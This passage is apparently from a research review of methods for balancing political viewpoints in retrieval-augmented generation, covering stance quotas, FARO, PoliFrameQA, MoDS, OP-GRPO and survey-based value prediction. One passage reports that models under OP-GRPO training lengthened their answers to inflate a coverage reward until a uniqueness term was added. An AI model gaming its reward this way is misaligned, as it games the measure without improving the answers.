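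The instruction alone removed about a third of the tilt in one direction and a tenth in the other. The base prompt told the model to use only the documents, so the instruction couldn't make up for arguments they lacked. Together, the quota and the instruction brought both averages within the margin of error of zero. The combination had a similar effect with four other generators, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot. Extra supporting documents had pushed those models to between +0.318 and +0.495, and the combination brought them down to between +0.045 and +0.063.

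MMR did better than the immigration example would suggest, roughly halving the tilt in both directions. A language model wrote the added documents, which were slightly more alike than the human-written ones, so MMR's penalty on similarity may have excluded some of them. In the collection with extra opposing texts, MMR gave the model fewer added documents than the quota did, an average of 0.90 against 0.99, yet the answers leaned further toward the opposing side. Removing some documents from the larger side doesn't guarantee that documents from the other side will replace them. With extra supporting texts, however, the difference between MMR and the quota was too small to be sure of. The quota could also draw on the top 50 documents, while MMR had only the top 20.

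The average stance can be near zero even if no single answer is balanced, because 105 answers for and 105 against would also average zero. A further test on the original collection, with no added documents, better reflects ordinary use. In that test, GPT-5.4 rated how well each answer covered the relevant arguments, from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 4.0 to 4.5 with the quota and instruction, while accuracy, support from the sources and average stance hardly changed. The answers written without the quota and instruction had been balanced as a group, but individual answers had left out arguments.

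The gain in coverage is probably smaller than half a point. Two people who rated a sample of 49 pairs found improvements of 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.73 when GPT-5.4 rated the same pairs. The test also changed both the documents and the prompt. Asking for both sides can broaden an answer even with the same documents, so the quota may account for only part of the gain.

The method takes little computing time. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor, it took just under a second.

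### Where a quota goes wrong

A quota of two, two and one gives both sides equal space whether the public is split 50/50 or 90/10. That suits a reader who is weighing the arguments better than one who wants to know what people think. The quota is also only appropriate for contested questions. All 210 of Yang and colleagues' questions were contested, so their results don't show what happens when someone asks about settled science. For such a question, the rule would search as far as rank 50 for two documents that deny the evidence. A developer needs an earlier step to decide which questions the quota applies to, and mistakes in that step would do more harm than a slightly uneven set of documents.

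The stance labels are another source of error. Yang and colleagues trained their classifier on some topics and tested it on others, where its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.889. It recognised neutral documents almost perfectly, so most of its mistakes were confusions between support and opposition, which matter most when filling a quota. In the two one-sided collections, 31% and 23% of questions had at least one wrong label among their five documents. Answers to these questions were not clearly more slanted under the full method, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

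One failure concerned whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote. Four of the five documents supported the machines and none opposed them, but the classifier labelled two as supporting, two as opposing and one as neutral. Two of the documents argued for voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier seems to have read their hostile tone as opposition to the machines. Political writing often argues in this way. For example, a column against open borders may mostly attack the politicians who defend them. When people check a sample of the labels, they should include plenty of texts that attack an alternative.

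Sometimes the collection has too few documents with a given stance to fill the quota. On whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription, 11 of the top 20 documents were in favour and nine were against. The classifier found no neutral document in the top 50, so the fifth place went to another supporting document. The answer supported over-the-counter sales both with and without the quota. Only 10 of 420 cases had such a shortage, but ProCon exists to collect arguments on both sides. A company's files or a local newspaper's archive will often contain a much narrower range of views.

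### Tilting the search against the model's own lean

A quota assumes that balanced documents lead to balanced answers. That need not happen if the generator already favours one side. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied how the leanings of the retriever and the generator combine, and described the result with a straight line:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the average lean of the answers, E is the lean of the top-ranked documents, and L is the lean of the generator without documents. All three run from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). The sensitivity s measures how strongly the generator follows the documents, and ε covers everything else, such as how relevant a document is.

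To vary E, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small embedding model. Each training example paired a question with conservative and liberal documents, and training moved the question's embedding closer to those of the conservative documents. They trained 60 versions at different strengths for political questions, and 60 more for questions about whether answers name men or women. They then connected 20 versions from each set to six language models. For each of 200 political questions, a model read one retrieved document and chose between a liberal and a conservative answer.

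The political lean of the answers rose almost linearly with that of the documents, but for most models a neutral retriever didn't produce neutral answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.85 (negative scores are liberal) without documents and −0.50 with the original retriever, which scored −0.43. Its answers were balanced only when the retriever leaned conservative at about +0.40, which means 70 conservative documents for every 30 liberal ones if every document takes a side. Mistral 7B needed a retriever at +0.53, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B needed only +0.04, and Gemma 2 27B needed a liberal lean of −0.22.

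The results for Llama 405B suggest that simply having a document to read has a large effect. The model scored −0.81 without documents and −0.47 with the original retriever. A line through the second result and the balance point has a slope of about 1 and predicts a lean of only −0.04 when the documents are neutral on average, compared with −0.81 if L alone set the starting point. So ε is large here, and nearly all of this model's own lean disappeared once it had a document to read. Smaller models kept more of their lean. However, the prompt made following the document easy by asking for the best answer "based on the CONTEXT".

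Choosing at random among the top-ranked documents didn't help, because nearly all of the top eight leaned the same way. Fine-tuning made ordinary searches only modestly worse. On a standard set of retrieval tasks, the politically adjusted versions scored between 0.481 and 0.526, compared with 0.526 for the original.

To balance the answers, the builder gives the generator an unbalanced set of documents. This is awkward for pluralism, because a reader who follows the citations would find mostly conservative sources under an answer presented as balanced. The right mix of documents also depends on the generator, so the builder has to measure it again after every upgrade. Qwen 2 7B, one of the models Kim and colleagues tried, leaned so strongly and was influenced so little by the documents that no version of the retriever could balance it. The labels are also unreliable, since three people who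 sorted political documents into left, centre and right agreed only 64% of the time.

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extend the approach to several documents and leave the embedding model alone. Their formula gives each position in the prompt its own weight:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

Eₚ is the average lean of the documents in position p over all the questions, and b is the lean that remains when those averages are zero. The researchers found the weights by varying the mix of liberal and conservative documents at each position and recording how the answers changed. On political questions, the first documents had the most influence on the answers from Llama and Gemma, while the positions had more equal influence on Qwen's. Moving a document from first place to fifth can therefore change the answer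 even when the set stays the same, and a stance quota that ignores order does not account for this.

Their algorithm, FARO, then looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted lean within 0.1 of zero. It gives each document a bonus or penalty based on its side and position, finds the best arrangement for each question, and tries 81 strengths for these bonuses and penalties. The table gives results for 200 political questions, each with five documents from a collection split equally between liberal and conservative statements. As before, the models chose between two answers.

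| Model | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | FARO | Relevance score with FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | −0.25 | +0.04 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.23 | −0.37 | +0.08 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.00 |

The relevance score is 1 for the five most relevant of 20 candidate documents and 0 for the five least relevant. FARO balanced three of the four models with little loss of relevance but did almost nothing for Gemma. Questions about historical figures were harder to balance because the collection was mostly about men. With five documents, Llama's lean towards naming men fell from 0.66 to 0.13 and Gemma's from 0.42 to 0.25.

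Ordinary retrieval appears to make Mistral and Gemma more one-sided in the table because a refusal counts as zero, and both models often refused to choose when they had no documents. Gemma refused 89% of the political questions without documents, so its score of −0.10 means that nearly all of its few answers were liberal. Counting only the questions it answered, its lean was about −0.9 without documents and −0.2 with five. Mistral's lean, corrected in the same way, went from about −0.65 to −0.38. Ordinary retrieval from an even collection therefore moved the answers of all four models towards the centre before FARO changed anything, though Gemma and Mistral each answered a different set of questions with documents than without.

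FARO balances answers as a group, not individually. A system that always took the liberal side on guns and the conservative side on tax could score exactly zero, but a user who asked only about guns would never see the conservative side. FARO is therefore closer to distributional pluralism with a half-and-half target than to Overton pluralism. Because the models had to choose one of two answers, the tests of FARO and of the adjusted embedding models don't show how either would affect an answer that can present several views. For a builder who wants both sides in every answer, a quota is more direct, and Zhao and colleagues' weights can help order the documents.

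### Questions with more than two sides

The quota, the adjusted embedding models and FARO all divide opinion into two camps, but many questions have more than two answers. If a user asks whether the country should cut immigration, people who want more of it and people who want to keep it at the present level both count as opposing. A system could fill its two opposing places with calls for an increase and still count as perfectly balanced, even though it left out keeping the present level, the most popular option in the Gallup poll.

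A method that works with any number of views must track which ones it has already covered. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a candidate document's value as the number of views it supports that no document selected so far supports. If the selection already includes a document arguing for an increase, a second one has a value of zero, while a document arguing for the present level has a value of one.

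New questions don't come with these labels, so Duan and colleagues trained a simple ranker, LMVU, to predict each candidate document's value. They trained it on questions for which people had already marked the views in each document. Each training example compared two candidates for the same partly filled prompt, one of which added more new views than the other. For a new question, LMVU scores each candidate using only its length, its similarity to the question and its similarity to the documents already picked. It adds the highest-scoring candidate that fits, updates the scores and repeats until the space runs out.

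On a World Values Survey question about perceived corruption in institutions, MMR filled a 1,024-token prompt with documents covering three of the four marked views, missing the people who saw no corruption. LMVU covered all four in the same space. Averaged over whole benchmarks, LMVU's improvement was modest, at most 4.7 percentage points of coverage over the best competing method. One of the four benchmarks was so easy that full coverage on it means little.

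LMVU shares a weakness with MMR because it mostly measures how similar embeddings are. If the embedding model places a view and its denial close together, the ranker has little information to distinguish them. LMVU's training data also define views loosely. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, the three "viewpoints" on taking part in elections come from people who voted, didn't vote or weren't eligible, which differ more in experience than in opinion.

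A builder who already has a list of views can avoid some of this by labelling each candidate passage with the views it supports and reserving a place for each view. For immigration, a prompt with five documents could include one for each of the three options in the poll and two more for whichever options have the most varied arguments. The classifier will probably make more mistakes than one that sorts documents into for, against and neutral, because it has more categories to distinguish. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control, so five documents would leave out at least one unless a document expressed more than one. Shorter excerpts would make room for all six, but they might cut the reasons that make a view persuasive to the people who hold it.

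## Keeping disagreement in the written answer

A generator given documents from every side still has to condense them into a few paragraphs, and what it leaves out can slant the answer even if every sentence is true. For example, an answer about a new immigration law might give the cost of enforcing it but omit the number of workers it would admit. Media researchers use the term *informational bias* for slant that comes from selecting or emphasising some facts over others.

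Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, measured how much of this slant passes from news articles into answers. They gave the generator one article each from the left, the centre and the right, so a side could be lost only when the generator wrote the answer.

### Three articles, one answer

Their benchmark, PoliFrameQA, uses sets of three articles that AllSides matched on the same story, one left-leaning, one centre and one right-leaning. The texts average about 87 words. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each set, and the researchers kept the 1,907 that each of the three articles could answer on its own. Without this filter, a fact might be missing from one side's account only because the article was about something else.

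GPT-4o-mini then answered each question three times, using a different article each time, and another model split these reference answers into about 71,400 short facts. About 47,000 are shared, meaning they appear in more than one side's answer. A detector sorted the rest into about 19,200 neutral facts and 5,200 slanted ones.

A slanted fact is one whose inclusion could sway readers, judged against what the other two sides reported, even if it is true. Every human rater called "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" slanted, and none did so for "Netanyahu is 70 years old". They split three to two over "The errors were described as 'fundamental'", and their overall agreement was moderate. The detector matched the raters' majority slightly better than a single rater matched the others (0.45 against 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so its labels can be used to compare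 systems but are unreliable for any single fact.

The benchmark has three measures for an answer written from all three articles:

coverage = shared and neutral facts in the answer / all shared and neutral facts

slant ratio = slanted facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

share reproduced from one side = that side's slanted facts in the answer / all of that side's slanted facts

A good answer has high coverage and low values on the other two measures. Those two have to be read alongside coverage because an empty answer contains no slant.

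### One question scored by hand

One question is how Dan Bishop's association with Donald Trump influenced his victory in a special election to Congress in North Carolina. Given all three articles, a model answered that the association had energised Republican support and that Trump's rally on the eve of the vote had helped Bishop win narrowly. It added that the result showed the importance of consolidating the party's base after controversies over election fraud.

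The left-leaning reference answer yielded 11 facts. The table leaves out one duplicate and one fragment, and its labels are manual judgements, not the detector's output.

| Fact from the left-leaning reference answer | Label | In the full answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop is associated with Trump | Neutral | Yes |
| The association probably brought Bishop support | Neutral | Yes |
| Bishop won narrowly | Neutral | Yes |
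| The election was significant for Bishop | Neutral | No |
| The district had faced election controversies | Neutral | Yes |
| The support was crucial to the win | Slanted | Arguably |
| The controversies suggest that the party needed to do more | Slanted | Arguably |
| It needed to do more to keep suburban voters | Slanted | No |
| It needed to do more before the 2020 elections | Slanted | No |

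Four of the five neutral facts appear, so coverage of this side is 0.8. The share of slanted facts depends on how strictly the answer is read. A strict reader would count none of the four, because "helped" is weaker than "crucial" and consolidating a base is not the same as doing more. A lenient reader would count both of these, for a share of 0.5. The full answer contains about 11 claims, so the slant ratio is either 0 or about 0.18. A complete score would also include the facts from the other two articles.

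Judgements like these matter a lot because the average side has only 0.9 slanted facts per question. One decision about wording can move a side's score on a question from 0 to 1, so a score means little unless it is averaged over many questions. The example also shows that the documents' influence is hard to isolate. The passages that Lai and colleagues quote from the three articles all describe the vote as still to come, so the information about the narrow win may have come from the model's training.

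### Slant from every side

The table gives the results for all 1,907 questions.

| Model | Coverage | Slant ratio | Left's slanted facts reproduced | Centre's | Right's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.587 | 0.113 | 0.620 | 0.656 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 |
| TxGemma 9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
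| Llama 2 7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 |

The margins of error are about 0.01 for coverage, 0.005 for the slant ratio and 0.03 for each side's share. GPT-4o-mini had the best coverage, but Lai and colleagues leave it out of their ranking because it also wrote the reference answers. Qwen2 7B ranks first among the other models.

Even the best answers therefore left out more than 40% of the shared and neutral facts. Some loss was inevitable, since the three reference answers total about 186 words and Qwen2's answers averaged 94. But the models did not filter out the slant when they shortened the material. They reproduced between 49% and 68% of each side's slanted facts, roughly the same rate as for ordinary facts.

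This has some benefit for a builder who wants pluralism, because a side's slanted facts are often the ones its supporters care about most, and an answer without them might satisfy nobody. Attribution is important because "critics call the policy anti-immigrant" reports a view, while "the policy is anti-immigrant" adopts it. PoliFrameQA doesn't score this difference separately.

The abstract goes further and reports that these systems "selectively amplify bias from certain political leanings", but the intervals don't support that. The four ranked models reproduced a larger share from the right than from the centre, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and the interval for each model includes zero. Llama 2 had the largest gap, with an interval of −1.3 to +7.5. All four gaps are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the models answered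 the same questions from the same articles.

The direction of the gap isn't stable either. On the first 500 questions, Qwen2 reproduced more from the centre than from the right. When the researchers regenerated DeepSeek's answers to 100 questions, a gap of +11 points became −10 in one run and −6 in another. The prompt also always listed the articles in the order left, centre, right, so an effect of that order could be mistaken for political slant. Lai and colleagues report all of this in the body of the paper and call the pattern a tendency. It is safe to conclude that slant came through from every side, and that any difference between sides was too small to measure here.

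### Instructions, preference training and larger models

Lai and colleagues tested on 500 questions whether a prompt is enough to make a model's answers neutral. One prompt defined left-, centre- and right-leaning reporting and asked for a balance, and the other briefly asked the model to be neutral. They also tried two kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model on pairs of better and worse answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers. Here, the better answer in each pair was the one that reproduced less of the three sides' slant.

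| Method | Llama 2 7B: coverage | Slant ratio | Qwen2 7B: coverage | Slant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.540 | 0.100 |
| Definitions and a request for balance | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.448 | 0.071 |
| Short request for neutrality | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.428 | 0.067 |
| RLHF | 0.404 | 0.064 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.206 | 0.024 |

Every method lowered both the slant ratio and coverage. The prompts barely lowered Llama 2's coverage but lowered Qwen2's by about ten points. DPO cut the slant ratio by two thirds or more, but it also cut Llama 2's coverage by about half and Qwen2's by more than half.

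Lai and colleagues conclude that the methods work mostly by making the model say less. The fall in coverage fits this, but after DPO both models reproduced a larger share of the slanted facts from all three sides, the opposite of what the training rewarded. If an answer contains more slanted facts but their share of the answer falls to a third of what it was, the answer must contain about three times as many facts in total. Perhaps the averages cover different sets of answers, or the trained models padded their answers with irrelevant claims. Either way, no method clearly kept the ordinary facts while removing the slanted ones.

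Larger models did no better. In the Qwen2.5 family, coverage was almost the same at 7 billion parameters (0.387) as at 72 billion (0.373). The slant ratio fell from 0.115 to 0.090, but the larger model reproduced more of every side's slanted facts. Llama 3.1's slant ratio did not improve between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Newer models had lower coverage than older ones, partly because their answers were shorter. But Qwen3 8B had lower coverage than Qwen2 7B (0.378 against 0.540) even though it wrote nearly as much. Lai and colleagues suggest that newer models paraphrase more, in which case the matching step may miss facts that a reader would recognise.

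All of these models are old or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026. The oldest dates from 2023, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. The results are a reason to test current models for slant, but they don't reliably predict how much slant those tests will find.

### Why a model follows one document over another

When documents conflict, the answer depends partly on what the model would have written without them. But Kim and colleagues and *MillStone* showed that the documents can outweigh a model's own leaning.

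Researchers have also looked for features of a document that make a model follow it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and made it choose an answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model chose the answer it supported. They showed each pair in both orders because earlier work had found that order alone can change the model's answer.

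Relevance to the question had the clearest effect. Opening a paragraph with a statement that it was about the question raised its win rate substantially, although the statement contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the paragraph in a more objective tone had little effect or lowered the win rate. Asking the models how convincing a paragraph was didn't help predict their choices.

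The models are long out of date (they include Llama 2 and the first GPT-4), and a forced choice between two paragraphs is far from ordinary use. Wan and colleagues also removed any paragraph that, on its own, didn't lead the model to the answer the paragraph supported. This was a sensible way to catch wrong labels, but it also removed the cases in which the model kept its prior view, so the study can't show how common those cases are.

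If the finding about relevance still holds, the wording of a question biases the answer twice, first in the search and again when the generator weighs the documents. When a user asks whether the "border crisis" calls for less immigration, both stages would favour documents that use that phrase over documents from groups that describe the issue in other terms.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) attributed conflicting facts to different kinds of source and found that models consistently preferred those from governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. That order is reasonable for a population figure but would be a problem for opinions, because a forum post by a nurse or a migrant may be the best available statement of a view that a government page only describes. The experiment covered facts, so a developer would need to repeat it with opinions, for instance by attributing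 the same argument to different sources.

*Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests how to separate the remaining influences. It considers how strongly a model remembers a fact and presents the contrary evidence stated once, repeated word for word, paraphrased or implied. The same design would show whether five posts repeating one complaint outweigh a single post making a different one.

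### Recognising the kind of conflict first

Documents can disagree for reasons that call for different answers. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted 458 questions and their search results into five types. If the documents agree, the model should answer directly. If they give compatible partial answers, it should combine them. If some are outdated, it should use the recent ones, and if some contain misinformation, it should ignore the misinformation. It should describe a debate and summarise each side neutrally only if the documents express incompatible opinions or report incompatible findings. The annotators distinguished this type from compatible partial answers by asking whether one person could agree with all of the documents.

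Conflicting opinions were the hardest type of question. Given an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode behaved as expected on 36.2% of these questions, compared with 74% to 83% on the other types. The failed answers that the researchers read by hand either gave only one view or gave several but strongly favoured one. All the sides were in the prompt, so better retrieval would not have fixed these answers.

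A simple two-step method doubled the score. The model first classified the conflict, then wrote its answer with that label in the prompt, and it behaved as expected on 73.3% of the questions about conflicting opinions. With the correct label from a human, the figure was 87.9%. The model could evidently write a balanced answer but often failed to notice that the question called for one.

On questions where the sources agreed, the extra step reduced correct behaviour from 78.4% to 74.7%. It fell to 71.0% when the model chose the label and wrote the answer in a single pass. Some of those errors create false balance. The best model chose the right label out of five only 65.3% of the time, so classification has the most room for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the answers, including its own. Its grades matched people's on 89% of a sample, so grading errors are too rare to explain a gain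 of 37 points.

A later study found less benefit from instructions. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B conflicting web passages on 100 contentious subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. They split the reports into individual claims and measured the share that one passage supported and another contradicted. With a plain prompt, the share was 51% to 54%. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered it by one or two points. A longer list of rules did no better, and with it Qwen3's share rose to 56%.

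Cattan and colleagues judged whole answers, while Liu and colleagues judged claims one at a time. Suppose a report states that one source finds infinite scrolling helpful to readers and another finds it tiring. A reader would call this balanced, but splitting it into claims produces two one-sided statements, each of which another passage contradicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suspect that it explains why detailed rules about attribution didn't improve the score. For contested questions, it is better to judge the whole answer.

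Their measure may be more useful for correcting drafts. They showed models which claims in a first draft had conflicting evidence and asked for a second attempt. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of four models by 1 to 4 percentage points. Nobody has yet reported whether the same method restores opinions missing from a draft.

### Giving each document its own turn

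A more thorough approach is to plan the disagreement before writing. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, modelled their system on a panel discussion. It answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is law school worth it?" in four steps:

1. A planner reads extracts from every document and chooses a few topics, such as cost and the job market.
2. For each topic, a moderator selects the documents that have something to contribute and writes a separate question for each of them.
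3. For each selected document, a "speaker" (a language model that receives passages from that document alone) finds the three passages that best match its question and lists the points for "yes" and "no".
4. The system collects the points in an outline, with their stance and source, and a model turns the outline into a summary with citations.

The third step keeps one document from crowding out another, because a speaker never receives the competing documents. The separate questions address the wording problem described above. A document about tuition fees gets a question about fees, so it isn't ranked by its similarity to "Is law school worth it?"

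Balepur and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on two collections, each with about ten documents per question. They counted how many documents each summary cited and measured how far the stances of the cited documents were from an even split. An even split scores 0, four citations on one side and one on the other score 0.19, and citations from a single side score 0.69. The table shows results for three-paragraph summaries of debates from Debatepedia, a website that lists arguments for and against.

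| Method | Documents cited in the summary | Documents cited per paragraph | Imbalance per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 28% | 0.43 |
| Best-matching passages from all documents | 61% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Summarise each document, then merge | 79% | 36% | 0.30 |
| MoDS | 87% | 61% | 0.13 |

Across both collections, MoDS beat the next-best method by 38% on the share of documents cited within each paragraph and by 48% on balance within each paragraph. Balance within a paragraph matters because a reader may look at only one part of a summary, such as the part about cost. A summary can be balanced overall and still put all the "yes" points under one heading and all the "no" points under another.

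The 76 people who rated the Debatepedia summaries found those from MoDS more balanced, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for those from the single prompt. For individual paragraphs, the balance averages were 3.84 and 2.78. Readability was nearly the same (4.43 and 4.44), even though the MoDS summaries used more sources. On the other collection, the method that summarised each document and merged the results scored almost as high for balance as MoDS (3.94 and 4.04).

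Most of the improvement came from using separate speakers. When the researchers instead put the extracts from all the documents into one prompt, the share of documents that contributed to each topic in the outline fell from 78% to 46%, and the number of points fell by more than half. This suggests that a stance quota would work better if the model then read the chosen documents one by one.

The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and current models handle long prompts better, so the single prompt would probably do better today. MoDS also needs many model calls for each answer. Its citations show that a summary used a document, but they are little evidence that the document's author would accept the paraphrase. The speakers' labels were about 80% accurate. They were also limited to "yes" or "no", so MoDS, like the stance quota, is weak on questions with more than two sides.

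### Training a model to give several views

Another line of work leaves out the documents and changes the model. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to list several perspectives and then summarise them, without any request to do so in the prompt. Their method, OP-GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same question, scores each one and makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In simplified form, the score is

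reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of views on a reference list that the answer matches, uniqueness is the share of the answer's views that don't repeat one another, and format is worth up to 0.2. With five reference views, matching one more is worth 0.3, as much as the whole uniqueness term. The uniqueness term is still necessary because without it, answers kept getting longer during training as the model raised its coverage by adding text.

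Each generated view can match only one reference view, and only if each is the other's closest match. Otherwise one vague sentence about fairness could count as three different opinions. Dropping this rule cut one model's score on questions with five views from 54.6 to 39.4.

On the researchers' own test, which scores overlap with the reference views from 0 to 100, training raised Qwen3 8B's score from 21.0 to 47.2. When explicitly asked for several perspectives, the untrained model scored only 27.3 and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. The trained model's advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. On an adapted version of the benchmark behind the OvertonScore, it scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 for the untrained model with an explicit request and 0.441 for GPT-5.4. Automated judging of individual scores on that benchmark can be off by about 0.1, so even the gain over the untrained model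 is uncertain.

The drop is to be expected given how the reference lists were made. A language model wrote the listed views and people reviewed them, so training rewards a model for reproducing another model's account of what people believe. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

VISPA, the system that Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *VISPA*, needs no retraining of the language model. It starts with a list of 31 values, from tradition and security to karma and utilitarianism, and picks the six most relevant to the question. For each of the six, it adds a direction to the numbers that the model computes internally while writing:

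new state = old state + strength × direction for the value

This produces six comments, each written with a different value strengthened, and a final model merges them into one answer. Like MoDS, the method generates each perspective separately, but it draws the perspectives from inside the model.

On health questions, this raised the share of reference values covered by Llama 2 7B's answers from 20.8% to 35.9%, and by ChatGPT's from 26.7% to 34.9%. But for both Qwen2.5 models, the simpler method of prompting the model to play several roles did better, by 7.8 points for the smaller model and 4.8 for the larger. On a general question set, the two methods tied at about 30%.

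The choice of values made surprisingly little difference to coverage. Averaged over six models, coverage was 36.7% with the values VISPA selected, 36.3% with a fixed list of ten and 34.7% with six picked at random. Most of the gain over a plain answer therefore seems to come from writing several separate comments and merging them. An example from Zheng and colleagues may explain why selecting relevant values helps so little. For a dilemma about destroying an oil rig to save children from cancer, the system chose benevolence, harmfulness, justice, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and achievement. The reference list included property rights and the rule of law, which people would actually raise but which the selected values describe only loosely.

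Training of this kind might be enough to replace varied documents for familiar moral dilemmas, where the main positions have been in print for decades and a model has learned them all. It requires no search and doesn't depend on a document collection that covers every side. But it can only bring out views the model has already learned in some form. It can't provide arguments about a law passed last month, a small community's own description of its position, or a source that a reader could check. A model trained to list five perspectives may also make one up when only four exist.

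Views in the retrieved documents don't always reach the reader, as the 36% result for conflicting opinions shows. Training could help by making the generator more likely to detect a disagreement and set out every side. Neither OP-GRPO nor VISPA has been tested for this, since both sets of experiments ran without retrieval. A test would need four versions of one system, with and without the training and with and without documents, and people who hold each view to judge whether the answers state it fairly. If training helped only when there were no documents, a developer with a good document collection could skip it.

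## Using retrieved surveys and examples to represent a group's values

A user who asks how religious Republicans see immigration wants the model to represent one group's view faithfully, which is called steerable pluralism. A researcher who uses a model in place of a sample of voters needs distributional pluralism, which means the model gives each answer as often as the voters would. Articles for and against a policy are poorly suited to both uses because they don't show who accepts each argument or how many people do.

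Researchers have therefore tried retrieving other material: survey answers, summaries of the values of similar people, statements of a country's norms, and past requests to an assistant that group members have judged. Much of this comes from the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions of people around the world. Its latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, had nearly 95,000 participants in 64 countries or territories, according to *WorldValuesBench* (2024).

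### From a survey question to a predicted answer

*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) built its collection from descriptions of World Values Survey respondents instead of ordinary documents. For each respondent, a language model wrote one paragraph summarizing the answers to 207 value questions and another covering personal details such as country, age, religion and education. The system then predicted how people in other surveys had answered.

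One of these people was a 63-year-old middle-class Protestant man in the United States. The question was whether premarital sex is always wrong, almost always wrong, sometimes wrong or not wrong at all. The prediction takes five steps:

1. The system turns a description of the man's background into an embedding.
2. It compares this with the embeddings of the respondents' backgrounds and keeps the 100 closest.
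3. A reranker scores each of the 100 against the man's description, and the system keeps the top three.
4. The generator receives the man's description, the three people's value summaries and the question. Its instructions are to find the closest match and infer how the man would respond.
5. It returns the number of one option.

Suppose the summaries describe a churchgoer with strict views on sexual morals, a believer who leaves such matters to each couple, and a man who thinks society has become too permissive. If the second person is closest to the target respondent in age, class and church, the generator might return option 3, "sometimes wrong".

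To score the prediction, Seo and colleagues count the first two options as 0 and the last two as 1. A prediction of "sometimes wrong" therefore counts as correct if the man answered "not wrong at all" and incorrect if he answered "almost always wrong", although both answers are one step from the prediction.

The search does not use the question, so the system would retrieve the same three people for a question about taxes. A paragraph that condenses 207 answers may also not mention sex at all.

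### How much the retrieved answers add

The table gives the share of correct predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on six regional surveys.

| Survey region | Question only | With the person's background | With background and three retrieved summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.602 |
| United States | 0.603 | 0.756 | 0.778 |
| China | 0.402 | 0.481 | 0.539 |
| India | 0.611 | 0.616 | 0.700 |
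| Latin America | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.503 |
| Africa | 0.392 | 0.556 | 0.595 |
| Average | 0.497 | 0.576 | 0.620 |

About two thirds of the average gain came from telling the model who the person was, and retrieval added 4.3 percentage points. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, retrieval added 3.2 points, bringing the average to 0.598. Both models barely improved when the prompt included five random survey examples, an approach Seo and colleagues took from *Self-Alignment* (2024).

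These scores are low for a choice between two values. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, and always giving the more common answer to each question would score at least 0.5 and often much more. Seo and colleagues did not include this second method among their baselines. In Latin America, even the full system barely reached 0.5.

They also gave the model a summary of a respondent's 207 answers, without any background, and had it predict that person's answers to other questions in the same survey. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.5% when it had only the person's background. Since a summary of someone's own answers did only slightly better than their background, summaries of three similar strangers can't be expected to help much.

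*AlignSurvey* (2025) found a smaller gain from examples. On one of its survey datasets, adding a few examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.8% to 33.9%. Scores from different studies are hard to compare, partly because they depend on how answers are obtained from the model. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that the method greatly affects how well predictions match individuals.

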